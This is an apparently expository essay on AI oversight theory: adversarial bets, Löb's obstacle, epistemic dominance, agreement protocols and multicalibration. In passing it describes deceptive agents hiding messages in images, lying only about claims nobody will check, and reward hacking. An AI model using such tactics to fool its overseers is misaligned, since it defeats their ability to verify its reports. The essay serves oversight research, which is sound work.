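This approach is better suited to an agent that chooses the questions. Suppose an overseer chooses in each round between a sure 20 cents and a bet that pays a dollar if a digit picked by the agent is a 7. If the agent always picks sevens, the hypothesis "take the bet, and expect a dollar" has a perfect record. The two conditions then require the overseer to take the bet almost always, even though it cannot compute any of the digits. The hypothesis applies to whatever bet is offered, so the overseer doesn't need to predict which digit the agent will pick.

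If the agent instead predicts the overseer's choice and picks a 7 only when the overseer is going to decline, the bet pays nothing whenever the overseer takes it. The hypothesis that recommends the sure 20 cents is right about the payoff, so the overseer learns to take the 20 cents and decline the bet. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a similar case, the adversarial offer.

These guarantees, too, hold only in the limit. They also concern only the reward in the current round, so the overseer may learn to accept offers that leave it with worse choices later. Most importantly, someone must provide the correct reward after every round. A logical inductor can wait as long as it takes for a proof, but this overseer learns nothing from a bet that nobody can settle. The rewards must also reflect what matters. If the reward is the same for cat pictures with and without hidden messages, the overseer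 will learn how well the agent keeps its promises about reward, but nothing about the messages.

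## Deferring to a reasoner one cannot follow

When nobody determines whether the agent's claims are true, an overseer cannot learn from results whether to accept them, but it may still know something general about how the agent reaches its conclusions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, so they had good reason to expect strong moves. The example comes from *Vingean reflection*, an article on how to reason about a mind whose exact outputs one cannot predict.

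### Trust by proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict form of such reasoning in 2013. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares continued the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Emmy, a character in Demski and Garrabrant, is an example of the situation they studied. She builds a successor more intelligent than herself and wants a proof, before she switches it on, that it will do only good things.

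Suppose the overseer accepts only what it can prove from a set of axioms $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent uses the same axioms but can find much longer proofs, and it takes an action $b$ only after proving from $T$ that $b$ is good. The overseer cannot work out which actions the agent will take, so it has to show for all $b$ at once that if the agent takes $b$, then $b$ is good.

Let $G_b$ stand for "$b$ is good" and $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", which is itself a statement of arithmetic. The overseer's argument has two steps:

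$$\text{the agent takes } b \;\Rightarrow\; \Box G_b \;\Rightarrow\; G_b .$$

The first step follows from the agent's design. The second looks harmless, since it assumes only that whatever $T$ proves is true. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that for every sentence $\varphi$,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi .$$

This follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, then $T$ together with not-$\varphi$ proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, which is equivalent to proving that the combined theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the combined theory must then be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

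Suppose an overseer could prove, for every action, that if its own proof system proves the action good, then the action is good. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones, before the agent had done any work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It affects only trust in advance. Once the agent hands over a finished proof, the overseer can check it line by line without relying on a general principle, but it is then retracing the agent's reasoning.

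Stronger axioms also avoid the obstacle. Let $T'$ be $T$ plus the principle $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ for every $\varphi$. An overseer that reasons from $T'$ can trust an agent that reasons from $T$. If that agent wants to build a successor it can trust in the same way, the successor needs weaker axioms again, so the method is poorly suited to a long line of self-improving agents. It works much better for an overseer judging a single agent, because adopting stronger axioms takes no extra computation. A mathematician who believes that ordinary arithmetic proves only truths can accept any sentence from a machine that prints only what it has proved in that arithmetic, even if the proof has a trillion lines.

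The mathematician does need to know that the machine works this way, and most useful conclusions have no proof. Deep Blue, for example, usually could not prove that a move would win. It estimated how good the resulting positions were, so trusting it meant trusting those estimates.

### A logical inductor and its later self

Logical inductors, the reasoners whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit, have a form of trust that applies to estimates. Let $f(n)$ be a day later than $n$, such as day $2^n$. The only condition on $f$ is that a program can compute $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$ itself, so the later day can be extremely distant. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

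$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n\bigr)\bigr]\;\gtrsim\; p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $\mathrm{Ind}$ is 0 when the later price is at most $p_n$ and rises smoothly to 1 as the price climbs to $p_n+\delta_n$. The sign $\gtrsim$ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right vanishes as $n$ grows. Roughly, conditional on its later price for a sentence being above 90 cents, the inductor already assigns the sentence a probability of at least 90%. If it assigns a 30% chance to such a price, it assigns at least 27% to the sentence being true and having that price.

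The threshold is smooth for the same reason that the traders' orders are continuous, which is that sentences can refer to their own prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day $f(n)$ is below 50 cents, a price above 50 cents would make it false, so the inductor could not trust that price if the threshold were sharp.

Here a weaker reasoner defers to a much stronger one, since by day $2^n$ the inductor has done far more computation than it could simulate on day $n$. It avoids the Löbian obstacle because it assumes only that its later prices are not systematically too high or too low, not that its later self is always right.

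Ignoring the smoothing, we can see why the theorem holds by considering two tickets on sale on day $n$. Ticket A pays a dollar if $\varphi_n$ is true and the later price is above $p$. Ticket B pays a dollar if the later price is above $p$. Suppose A costs less than $p$ times the price of B. A trader buys one A, sells $p$ units of B and keeps the difference. If the later price is $p$ or less, both tickets are worthless. If it is above $p$, A becomes an ordinary share in $\varphi_n$, which the trader sells on day $f(n)$ for more than $p$, covering what it owes on B. The trader profits either way, so such prices cannot persist.

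The argument fails if we replace the later price with a probability that another agent announces. When the agent announces 90%, ticket A again becomes a share in $\varphi_n$, but the trader can sell it only at the overseer's market price, which may be 10 cents, because the agent has not offered to buy. The overseer's prices therefore need not follow the agent's announcements, and they should not if the agent announces 90% for sentences that are true 10% of the time. Knowing that the agent is itself a logical inductor would not help much, because the logical induction criterion constrains only the long run.

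### Epistemic dominance

Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, asked what makes one party better informed than another when they have the same data but draw different inferences from it. Requiring all of the better-informed party's estimates to be closer to the truth is too strict, because learning a true fact can make some estimates less accurate. Suppose a die has landed on 2, and one party learns only that the number is even. Its probability for a 6 rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is further from the truth.

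Christiano's definition instead uses the viewpoint of a third party, with expectations $\mathbb{E}$. One set of beliefs $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominates another set $\mathbb{E}^2$ from this viewpoint if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\bigr].$$

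In other words, whatever the third party learns about the two sets of beliefs, its estimate of $X$ is its best guess at what $\mathbb{E}^1$ gives for $X$. Suppose it learns that $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is between 0.79 and 0.81 and that $\mathbb{E}^2[X]$ is between 0.29 and 0.31. Its best guess at $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is then between 0.79 and 0.81, so its estimate of $X$ must be too, and it gives the second opinion no weight once it has the first.

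A property is nice, roughly, if it is simple to define and a finite number of approximate readings of the two sets of beliefs can confirm it. Self-reference causes trouble here too. If $X$ is 1 when $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, a third party that learns that $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is below 1/2 knows that $X$ is 1, so the equation fails. Christiano thinks ruling out such cases requires at least some continuity condition, and is not sure the definition is exactly right.

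Dominance would solve the informed oversight problem. Let the third party be the overseer, let $\mathbb{E}^2$ be the agent's beliefs, and let $\mathbb{E}^1$ be those of an adviser that sets the agent's reward. The reward for each output $a$ is the adviser's estimate of the output's true value $U(a)$, and the agent chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ because $a_1$ earns more. Let $X=U(a_1)-U(a_2)$. The overseer learns that $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is positive, so by dominance it expects $a_1$ to be the better output. Learning more about the agent's beliefs would reverse this only if it also changed the overseer's expectation of the adviser's estimate. For example, if the agent knew of a message hidden in a cat picture, the adviser's estimate would already reflect it.

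### What it takes to dominate an agent

Applying the definition requires determining what the agent believes, and asking it is not enough if it may be hiding something. Christiano therefore considers many ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation $C$. One is to take its answers at face value. Another is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it values a pawn at three tempi (turns). A third is to ask how its behaviour depends on the facts. If $C$ outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then in this sense $C$ knows that 113,327 is prime.

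The adviser's beliefs, by contrast, are its answers to questions. Since some computations are more sophisticated than any fixed adviser, Christiano lets the adviser grow with the computation $C$ and writes it as $A[C]$. This family of advisers is ascription universal if, for every $C$, the answers of $A[C]$ dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to $C$. One candidate is a debate between AI systems with a human judge. Another is HCH, an imaginary setup in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

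In Christiano's test cases, $C$ searches for a program that correctly answers a set of past questions, then uses it on new ones. In the deduction case, this program reasons from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can work out how well the axioms predict the past answers, conclude by Bayes' rule that the axioms are probably true, and then make the same deductions from them.

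Suppose HCH initially assigns the axioms a probability of one in a thousand, and the axioms then correctly predict twenty yes-or-no answers with 90% confidence each. This evidence favours the axioms over coin-flipping by $(0.9/0.5)^{20}$, or about 127,000 to one, which raises their probability above 99%.

In the modelling case, the program simulates a physical situation and reads the answer off the result. HCH can again confirm the model from its past success, but it must also interpret the output. If the program simulates every atom of a room that contains Alice and Bob, a reasonable method might ascribe to the program beliefs about Alice and Bob. To match those beliefs, HCH must find a "bridging hypothesis" that links arrangements of atoms to facts about people. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than finding the physics.

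A harder case is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Among the tables that satisfy certain constraints, it picks the one that maximises a mathematical quantity. Its forecasts are good, but HCH does not know which rows stand for which facts, or why the method works. An argument that it works may be much longer than the program, or may not exist. HCH would have to infer an interpretation from the program's success, using the fact that a correct interpretation explains both the constraints and the good forecasts. Christiano calls this discussion speculative, and worries most about opaque methods that simply work. He is more hopeful about an agent that designs another agent, because an adviser that dominates the designer also has the designer's reasons for trusting the new agent.

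In the first two cases the adviser succeeds by following the agent's computation. Christiano wants $A[C]$ to be only slightly more powerful than $C$, with perhaps a few times as much compute. The overseer therefore avoids repeating the agent's work only because an adviser of at least the agent's size does it instead. In his idealised versions, perfect optimisation does some of that work without using the adviser's compute. His practical versions give the adviser hints, such as access to the internal values of the neural network it is judging.

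### Whose viewpoint, and which beliefs

Because the definition is relative to a viewpoint, people can disagree about which adviser to trust. It also requires the adviser to know everything the overseer knows. If the overseer thinks of a random number and $X$ is that number, the left-hand side of the equation is the number itself, while the right-hand side is what the overseer expects the adviser to guess. One commenter on the post suggested requiring only that, once the overseer knows the adviser's estimate of $X$, further facts about the two sets of beliefs leave its own estimate unchanged:

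$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[X\mid \mathbb{E}^1[X]\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[X\mid \mathbb{E}^1[X],\,\Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\bigr].$$

Christiano replied with a counterexample. Let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be two bits that the adviser knows and the overseer does not. The adviser knows only that $X$ is one of these bits, while the overseer knows that it is $Z_1$. If $Z_0 = 0$ and $Z_1 = 1$, the adviser's estimate of $X$ is 1/2, and so is the overseer's after hearing it. But if the overseer also learns that the adviser is sure $Z_1$ is 1, it knows that $X$ is 1. The proposed equation therefore fails, and the adviser again needs the overseer's private knowledge.

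Christiano accepts that depending on a viewpoint is a defect. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief, but does not know how to give one. For now, he considers the subjective version good enough for safety. People worry about a powerful agent because they expect it to find some trick that its overseer will miss. If $A[C]$ dominates $C$ from their viewpoint, they no longer expect $C$ to find such a trick, although it may still find one by luck. A search through enough computations will turn up a lucky one, so Christiano would apply the definition to the whole search.

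This reply covers what an overseer expects, but not whether the expectation is justified. An overseer that believes everything its adviser tells it satisfies the equation as easily as a careful one. The definition makes deference precise, but the grounds for deferring have to come from elsewhere, such as the Bayesian arguments in the deduction and modelling cases.

Another commenter objected that nobody can infer a computation's beliefs from its outputs without making assumptions about how it reasons. Christiano answered that the adviser has to beat every reasonable ascription of beliefs, so he does not need to find the true ones. Silly ascriptions do no harm because the adviser can easily beat them. For example, one could ascribe beliefs about what pleases God to a program that adds numbers. An ascription is hard to beat only if the computation has done work that makes the ascribed beliefs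 accurate.

"Reasonable" is hard to define. Christiano suggests that the method of ascription should not do the hard computation itself. A method is clearly unreasonable if it factors a 600-digit number that a program merely stores, then credits the program with knowing the factors. To beat that ascription, the adviser would have to factor the number too, although the program never did. But reading Alice's mood off a simulation of her atoms also takes computation, and it is less clear whether most of it happens in the simulation or in the reading. Christiano acknowledges that the boundary is vague and uses examples to mark it. Until someone makes it precise, nobody can prove that an adviser is universal.

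### Agreement by conversation

An overseer that is not ready to defer could discuss the question with the agent. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest, ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities must have equal estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They can reach equal estimates by taking turns announcing their current ones, each updating on the other's announcements.

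Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), asked how long this takes. Suppose Alice and Bob want their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to differ by at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. They need at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages, however much each of them knows. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is 2,000.

The proof uses the average square of the estimates over all the situations that the prior allows. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob's new estimate uses everything hers reveals and more, so its average square exceeds that of hers by the average squared difference between the two. If they still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the increase is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Since the average square cannot exceed 1, there are at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such steps. Alice and Bob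 can also reach agreement with two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low", and the number of messages needed is of the same order.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice then announces 90%. If they share a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. People don't behave this way in real conversations, and Aaronson concluded that the basic trouble is the assumption of a common prior.

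The assumption that both parties are ideal Bayesians matters more for an overseer. Ideal Bayesians have no logical uncertainty, so an overseer and an agent with the same prior and the same data would agree without communicating. The theorem is about differences in data, whereas the overseer's problem is a difference in computing power. Robin Hanson had earlier studied limited reasoners who try to estimate what an ideal Bayesian would believe. He showed that, under certain assumptions, if two of them knowingly disagree about the world, they must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world, such as a digit of π.

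Aaronson also gave a version for limited reasoners. It assumes that both parties can compute the quantity for any fully described state of the world, and can sample the states that either party considers possible. The parties add a little noise to their messages so that a small error in an estimate does not flip a message. They simulate the ideal conversation by sampling what the other might know, what the other might think they know, and so on. Even a referee with unlimited computing power could barely tell their conversation from one between ideal Bayesians.

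The number of steps does not depend on how much the parties know, but it grows exponentially with $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. For $\varepsilon=\delta=1/2$, Aaronson's bound exceeds $2^{36864}$ steps. The assumption that both parties can compute the quantity also excludes an overseer's hardest questions. For example, the overseer cannot take part if the quantity is a digit of π that only the agent can compute.

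Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior and lets $N$ parties discuss $M$ questions, each with up to $D$ possible states of the world. The parties first exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, then continue as in Aaronson's protocol. This takes at most on the order of

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

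messages. In the first term, each party can narrow down which of the $D$ states it considers possible at most about $D$ times, and each narrowing takes on the order of $N$ messages. In the worst case the parties keep talking until they have no distinctions left to reveal. Twenty yes-or-no facts already give about a million states, so the price of having no common prior grows exponentially with the number of facts. The second term is larger than it needs to be, because Nayebi quotes Aaronson's bound for many parties with $\delta$ squared. With the bound as Aaronson proved it, the term would be $M^2N^5/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$.

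Nayebi also proves that some cases require at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits under any protocol. This bound grows with the number of questions but not with $D$. A stronger bound, of order $MN^2\bigl(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$, applies only if the parties build a common prior in one particular way and no message shifts the probabilities too sharply. Here $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are. A protocol that doesn't meet these conditions might therefore avoid the dependence on $D$.

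For limited reasoners, the running time of Nayebi's procedure grows exponentially with $D$. Even with a common prior, two parties, one question and tolerances of 1/2, the bound on the number of steps has about nineteen trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so agreement may be possible in fewer steps.

Nayebi proves that any sampling protocol of this kind can need on the order of $e^D$ samples when two priors differ by only about $e^{-D}$, and concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that agents will exploit flaws in their reward somewhere. But the proposition shows only that sampling misses rare states, as random testing does.

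### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement alone is not evidence of truth, since two parties who ignore all their evidence and say 1/2 agree at once. Even sincere Bayesians can agree on a poor estimate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each see one random bit and want to know whether the two bits differ. Each gives this a probability of 1/2, so they agree from the start, even though they would know the answer if they exchanged their bits.

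The problem in the example is that each bit is worthless alone, but reduces the expected squared error by 1/4 for someone who already has the other. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy, meaning closeness to what the parties would believe if they pooled everything they know, if the parties' information has diminishing returns. Learning Alice's evidence must reduce the error less for someone who already has Bob's, and this must remain true after any partial disclosure by either side. Two parties with identical data meet the condition trivially, but the theorem assumes that each can work out everything its data imply, which the overseer cannot do.

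All these results also assume that the parties report what they believe. If the overseer is convinced that the agent is honest and well informed, a dishonest agent can announce 90% and the overseer will move to about 90%, so their agreement shows only that the overseer believed the agent. The probabilities in Aaronson's guarantee come from the shared prior, so the guarantee can fail if the world is unlike what both parties expected.

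*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior with a track record. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss one patient a day. They take turns giving estimates until the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and then both see the outcome. The two need only be "conversation calibrated" rather than ideal Bayesians. For the doctor, this means that on the days when the model's latest estimate is $v'$ and the doctor replies $v$ in a given round, the outcomes average $v$. The model has to meet the same condition on its replies to the doctor.

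If both parties meet this condition, over a long enough run they agree within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days, as in Aaronson's theorem. On days when they need to talk, their final estimates also have a lower squared error than either party's first estimates.

Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that stays approximately calibrated whoever it talks to. An overseer could use it against the agent that asks only about digits of π that are 7s. Suppose the agent says each day that the digit is a 7 with probability 100%, and someone computes the digit at the end of the day. Since the digit is always a 7, an overseer whose replies to "100%" are correct on average must also say 100% on almost all days, whereas a logical inductor could stay at 10%. The method works only on questions whose answers are eventually revealed.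 If the agent tells the truth about those but lies about digits that nobody will ever compute, the overseer's calibration record will be just as good.

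## Predictions that no affordable test can fault

Collina and colleagues' method compares estimates with outcomes only within groups of days on which the conversation went the same way. An overseer can usually sort an agent's claims in many other ways, such as by subject, length or the sources they cite. Any of these might reveal a group of claims whose probabilities are wrong, even if the overall record looks good. A stricter standard requires the probabilities to pass every test the overseer has enough compute to run. The overseer can hold the agent's announced probabilities to this standard, or build its own predictor that meets it.

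### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defined the standard for predictions such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Each patient either survives or does not, so nobody can observe a survival frequency for a single patient. The paper therefore uses the predictions to simulate outcomes. For each patient, we toss a coin that lands heads with the predicted probability and record heads as survival. The predictions are good if nobody can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

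Let $i$ be an individual from some distribution, $o^*_i$ the real outcome (1 or 0), $\tilde p_i$ the prediction, and $\tilde o_i$ a simulated outcome that is 1 with probability $\tilde p_i$. The predictor $\tilde p$ satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class $\mathcal{A}$ of distinguishers, with error $\varepsilon$, if every $A$ in the class has

$$\Bigl|\Pr\bigl[A(i,o^*_i;\tilde p)=1\bigr]-\Pr\bigl[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1\bigr]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

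The left side is the distinguisher's advantage. The individuals come from the same distribution in both cases, so a distinguisher can succeed only by detecting a difference in the outcomes. The definition also applies when the real outcomes are not random, for example when the "individuals" are mathematical claims and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true.

The standard also depends on how much access a distinguisher has to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a survival predictor. With no access, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. With sample access, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample. With oracle access, it can ask for predictions about other patients, perhaps to check whether a small change in a file changes the prediction. With code access, it can read the program itself.

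Seeing the predictions can make it much easier for a board to tell real data from simulated data. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are true, and a predictor gives 0.9 to 500 of them and 0.1 to the other 500 by a hidden rule unrelated to their truth. A board that sees only claims and outcomes finds about 500 true claims in both the real and the simulated data. If the board also sees the predictions, it can count the true claims that were given 0.9. It finds about 250 in the real data and 450 in the simulated data, a difference of 200 out of 1,000 claims, or an advantage of 0.2.

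A little algebra shows what any test must do to succeed. Let $w_i=A(i,1;\tilde p)-A(i,0;\tilde p)$, the change in the test's verdict when the outcome changes from 0 to 1. The difference between the two acceptance probabilities is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_i\,(o^*_i-\tilde p_i)\bigr],$$

so a test has an advantage only if it can predict the direction in which the predictions err. For a test that accepts exactly the true claims in some group, the advantage is the group's share of all claims times the gap between the group's true frequency and its average prediction.

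If the tests have no access to the predictions, outcome indistinguishability therefore means that the predictions have the right average in every group the tests can pick out, a property called multiaccuracy. With sample access, a test can also pick out the members of a group who received a particular prediction, so the predictor must be calibrated within every group. This is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make predictions fair to subgroups. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated overall but not for patients with a certain medical history. Dwork and colleagues proved that sample-access indistinguishability and multicalibration each guarantee the other for a closely related class of tests or groups.

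### Repairing a predictor

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 claims are true and a predictor gives every claim a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated. But suppose a test can pick out 200 of the claims, perhaps by their wording, and 150 of these are true. If the test accepts the true claims among the 200, it accepts 150 in the real data and about 100 in the simulated data. Its advantage is

$$\frac{150}{1000}-\frac{100}{1000}=0.05 .$$

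We can also use the test to repair the predictor. The new predictor checks whether a claim is one of the 200, and if so gives it 0.75. Of the other 800 claims, 350 are true, so it gives them $350/800=0.4375$. The test no longer has any advantage, and the average squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.234.

Another test may find fault with the new predictor, and repairing that fault may spoil the predictions for the original 200 claims. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that a loop of such repairs nevertheless comes to an end. Let $g(x)$ be the truth about $x$, $h(x)$ the current prediction, and $f$ any function in the class of tests, with values between −1 and 1. While some $f$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)]>\varepsilon$, the loop replaces $h$ by $h+\varepsilon f$. If the expectation is below $-\varepsilon$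 instead, it subtracts $\varepsilon f$. The squared error falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-h)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-h-\varepsilon f)^2\bigr]=2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)]-\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]>2\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^2 .$$

If a new prediction is below 0 or above 1, the loop moves it to the nearer end of the range, which can only bring it closer to the truth. A predictor that starts at 0.5 everywhere has a squared error of at most 1/4. The error cannot go below zero, so there are fewer than $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ repairs. For $\varepsilon=0.04$, that means at most 156. Trevisan and colleagues adjust out-of-range values slightly differently, which needs a longer proof but gives a limit of the same order.

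The loop also stops as soon as no test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. In the example, with $\varepsilon=0.04$ and only this one test, it would raise the prediction for the 200 claims from 0.5 to 0.54, then to 0.58, and stop. Their true frequency is 0.75, so the prediction is still 0.17 too low, but the group is only a fifth of all the claims, so the test's advantage is $0.2\times0.17=0.034$, which is within the limit.

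### Simple stand-ins for hard functions

The final predictor combines at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests, and nothing in the argument depended on how hard it is to compute the truth. This is the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. For every function $g$ with values between 0 and 1, every collection $\mathcal{F}$ of tests and every $\varepsilon$, there is a function $h$, built from on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ members of $\mathcal{F}$, such that for all $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$

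$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)h(x)]\bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

Trevisan and colleagues call $h$ a simulator of $g$. If the tests are circuits with a million components and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the simulator needs on the order of a hundred million components, however long $g$ takes to compute. The result is called a regularity lemma, after Endre Szemerédi's lemma in graph theory, which shows that every large network resembles one with a short description. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) gives a stronger version that covers answers several bits long and, like multicalibration, holds against tests that take the simulator's predictions as input.

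For an overseer, $g$ might be the function that gives the right answer to every question the agent can answer. By the lemma, there are probabilities for these answers that no test within the overseer's computational limits can fault, and computing them does not require the agent's computation. An overseer could use them as its own odds on a prover's claims in a debate.

However, the simulator $h$ need not be accurate. If no computation within the overseer's budget comes close to $g$, then neither does $h$. The lemma guarantees only that the tests cannot distinguish inputs where $h$ is too high from inputs where it is too low. For yes-or-no questions, Trevisan and colleagues also show that $h$ is nearly the best that an overseer with this budget can do. Its average distance from the truth is at most twice that of any function in the class, plus an error of order $\varepsilon$.

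The simulator also cannot be smaller than the tests it has to fool. For any size $s$, Trevisan and colleagues choose a function $g$ that no circuit of size $s$ can compute much better than chance, but that a somewhat larger circuit can compute exactly. Used as a test, the larger circuit distinguishes $g$ from every simulator of size $s$. This is a problem for an overseer that wants to run the predictor's code as part of a test, because its tests must then be larger than the predictor, and larger tests seem to require a larger predictor.

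### Fooling tests larger than the simulator

Dwork and colleagues had already avoided this problem when they constructed predictors for the oracle-access and code-access levels. If a test has size $s$ and can query the predictor $q$ times, their construction gives a predictor of size $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. They also proved, under plausible complexity assumptions, that no construction at these two levels can keep the predictor's size polynomial in both the size of the tests and $1/\varepsilon$. They argue that because these levels are so much more demanding, auditors of risk predictors should be able to query the program and not just see its past predictions.

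Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, drew out what the code-access construction implies for the regularity lemma. A supersimulator is a simulator that fools tests much larger than itself. For every yes-or-no function $g$ of $n$ bits, every whole number $k$ and every $\varepsilon$, there is a size $s$ with

$$n\le s\le n^{k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$$

and a simulator of size at most $s$ that fools every test of size up to $s^k$, with error $\varepsilon$.

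This does not contradict the lower bound, where $s$ is fixed first and the function is then chosen to be slightly too hard for that size. In the new theorem the function comes first, and $s$ may depend on it. To see why a suitable size exists, consider the sizes $n$, $n^k$, $n^{k^2}$ and so on, and the most accurate predictor of each size. If a test at the next size up can fault one of these predictors, adding the test to that predictor gives a new one of roughly the next size, with squared error lower by more than $\varepsilon^2$. That can happen only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, so at one of the first $1/\varepsilon^2$ or so sizes no such test exists.

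For $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Dwork and Tankala give an upper limit of $n^{10^{300}}$. A table of the answers to all $2^n$ questions would pass every test, and it is smaller than this limit unless the questions are more than about $10^{303}$ bits long. Some functions will have a suitable size far below the limit, but an overseer cannot learn that size from the theorem. For now, supersimulators are useful in proofs but not as practical predictors.

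One such proof limits what an overseer can learn by sampling. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) considers a small circuit that must decide whether an unknown yes-or-no function has some property, given the function's outputs on a few random inputs. It shows that any property the circuit can test this way is close to one that depends only on how often the function outputs yes in each part of some easily computed division of the inputs. If the function represents an agent's behaviour, the overseer can therefore learn little from a few samples beyond the agent's average behaviour on groups of inputs that the overseer can recognise.

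### The same condition from logical uncertainty

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, reached nearly the same standard by asking what probability a limited reasoner should give to a mathematical fact. In their example, a car passes with the number 7614829 on its licence plate, and a friend offers ten-to-one odds that the number is not prime. Nobody present can factor it in their head. But about one in sixteen numbers of this size is prime, and this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to

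$$\frac{1}{\ln 7614829}\times 2\times\frac32\times\frac54\approx 24\%.$$

At ten-to-one odds, the bet is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 9%. The bet loses because the number is $271\times 28099$ and so isn't prime, but 24% was still a good estimate for someone who could do only this arithmetic.

Logical inductors assign probabilities to every sentence, including some that nobody may ever settle. Kosoy and Appel consider only questions drawn at random from some distribution, whose difficulty grows with a number $k$. Let $f(x)$ be the true answer to question $x$. An estimator $P$ that runs in polynomial time is optimal if every other polynomial-time estimator $Q$ satisfies

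$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks towards zero. They also define a version in terms of an adversary $S$, which sees the question and the estimate and tries to predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. It must fail, in the sense that

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x,P(x))\bigr]\bigr|\le\varepsilon(k)$$

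for every bounded polynomial-time $S$. This is the condition that multicalibration imposes, with $S$ in the role of the weight $w_i$.

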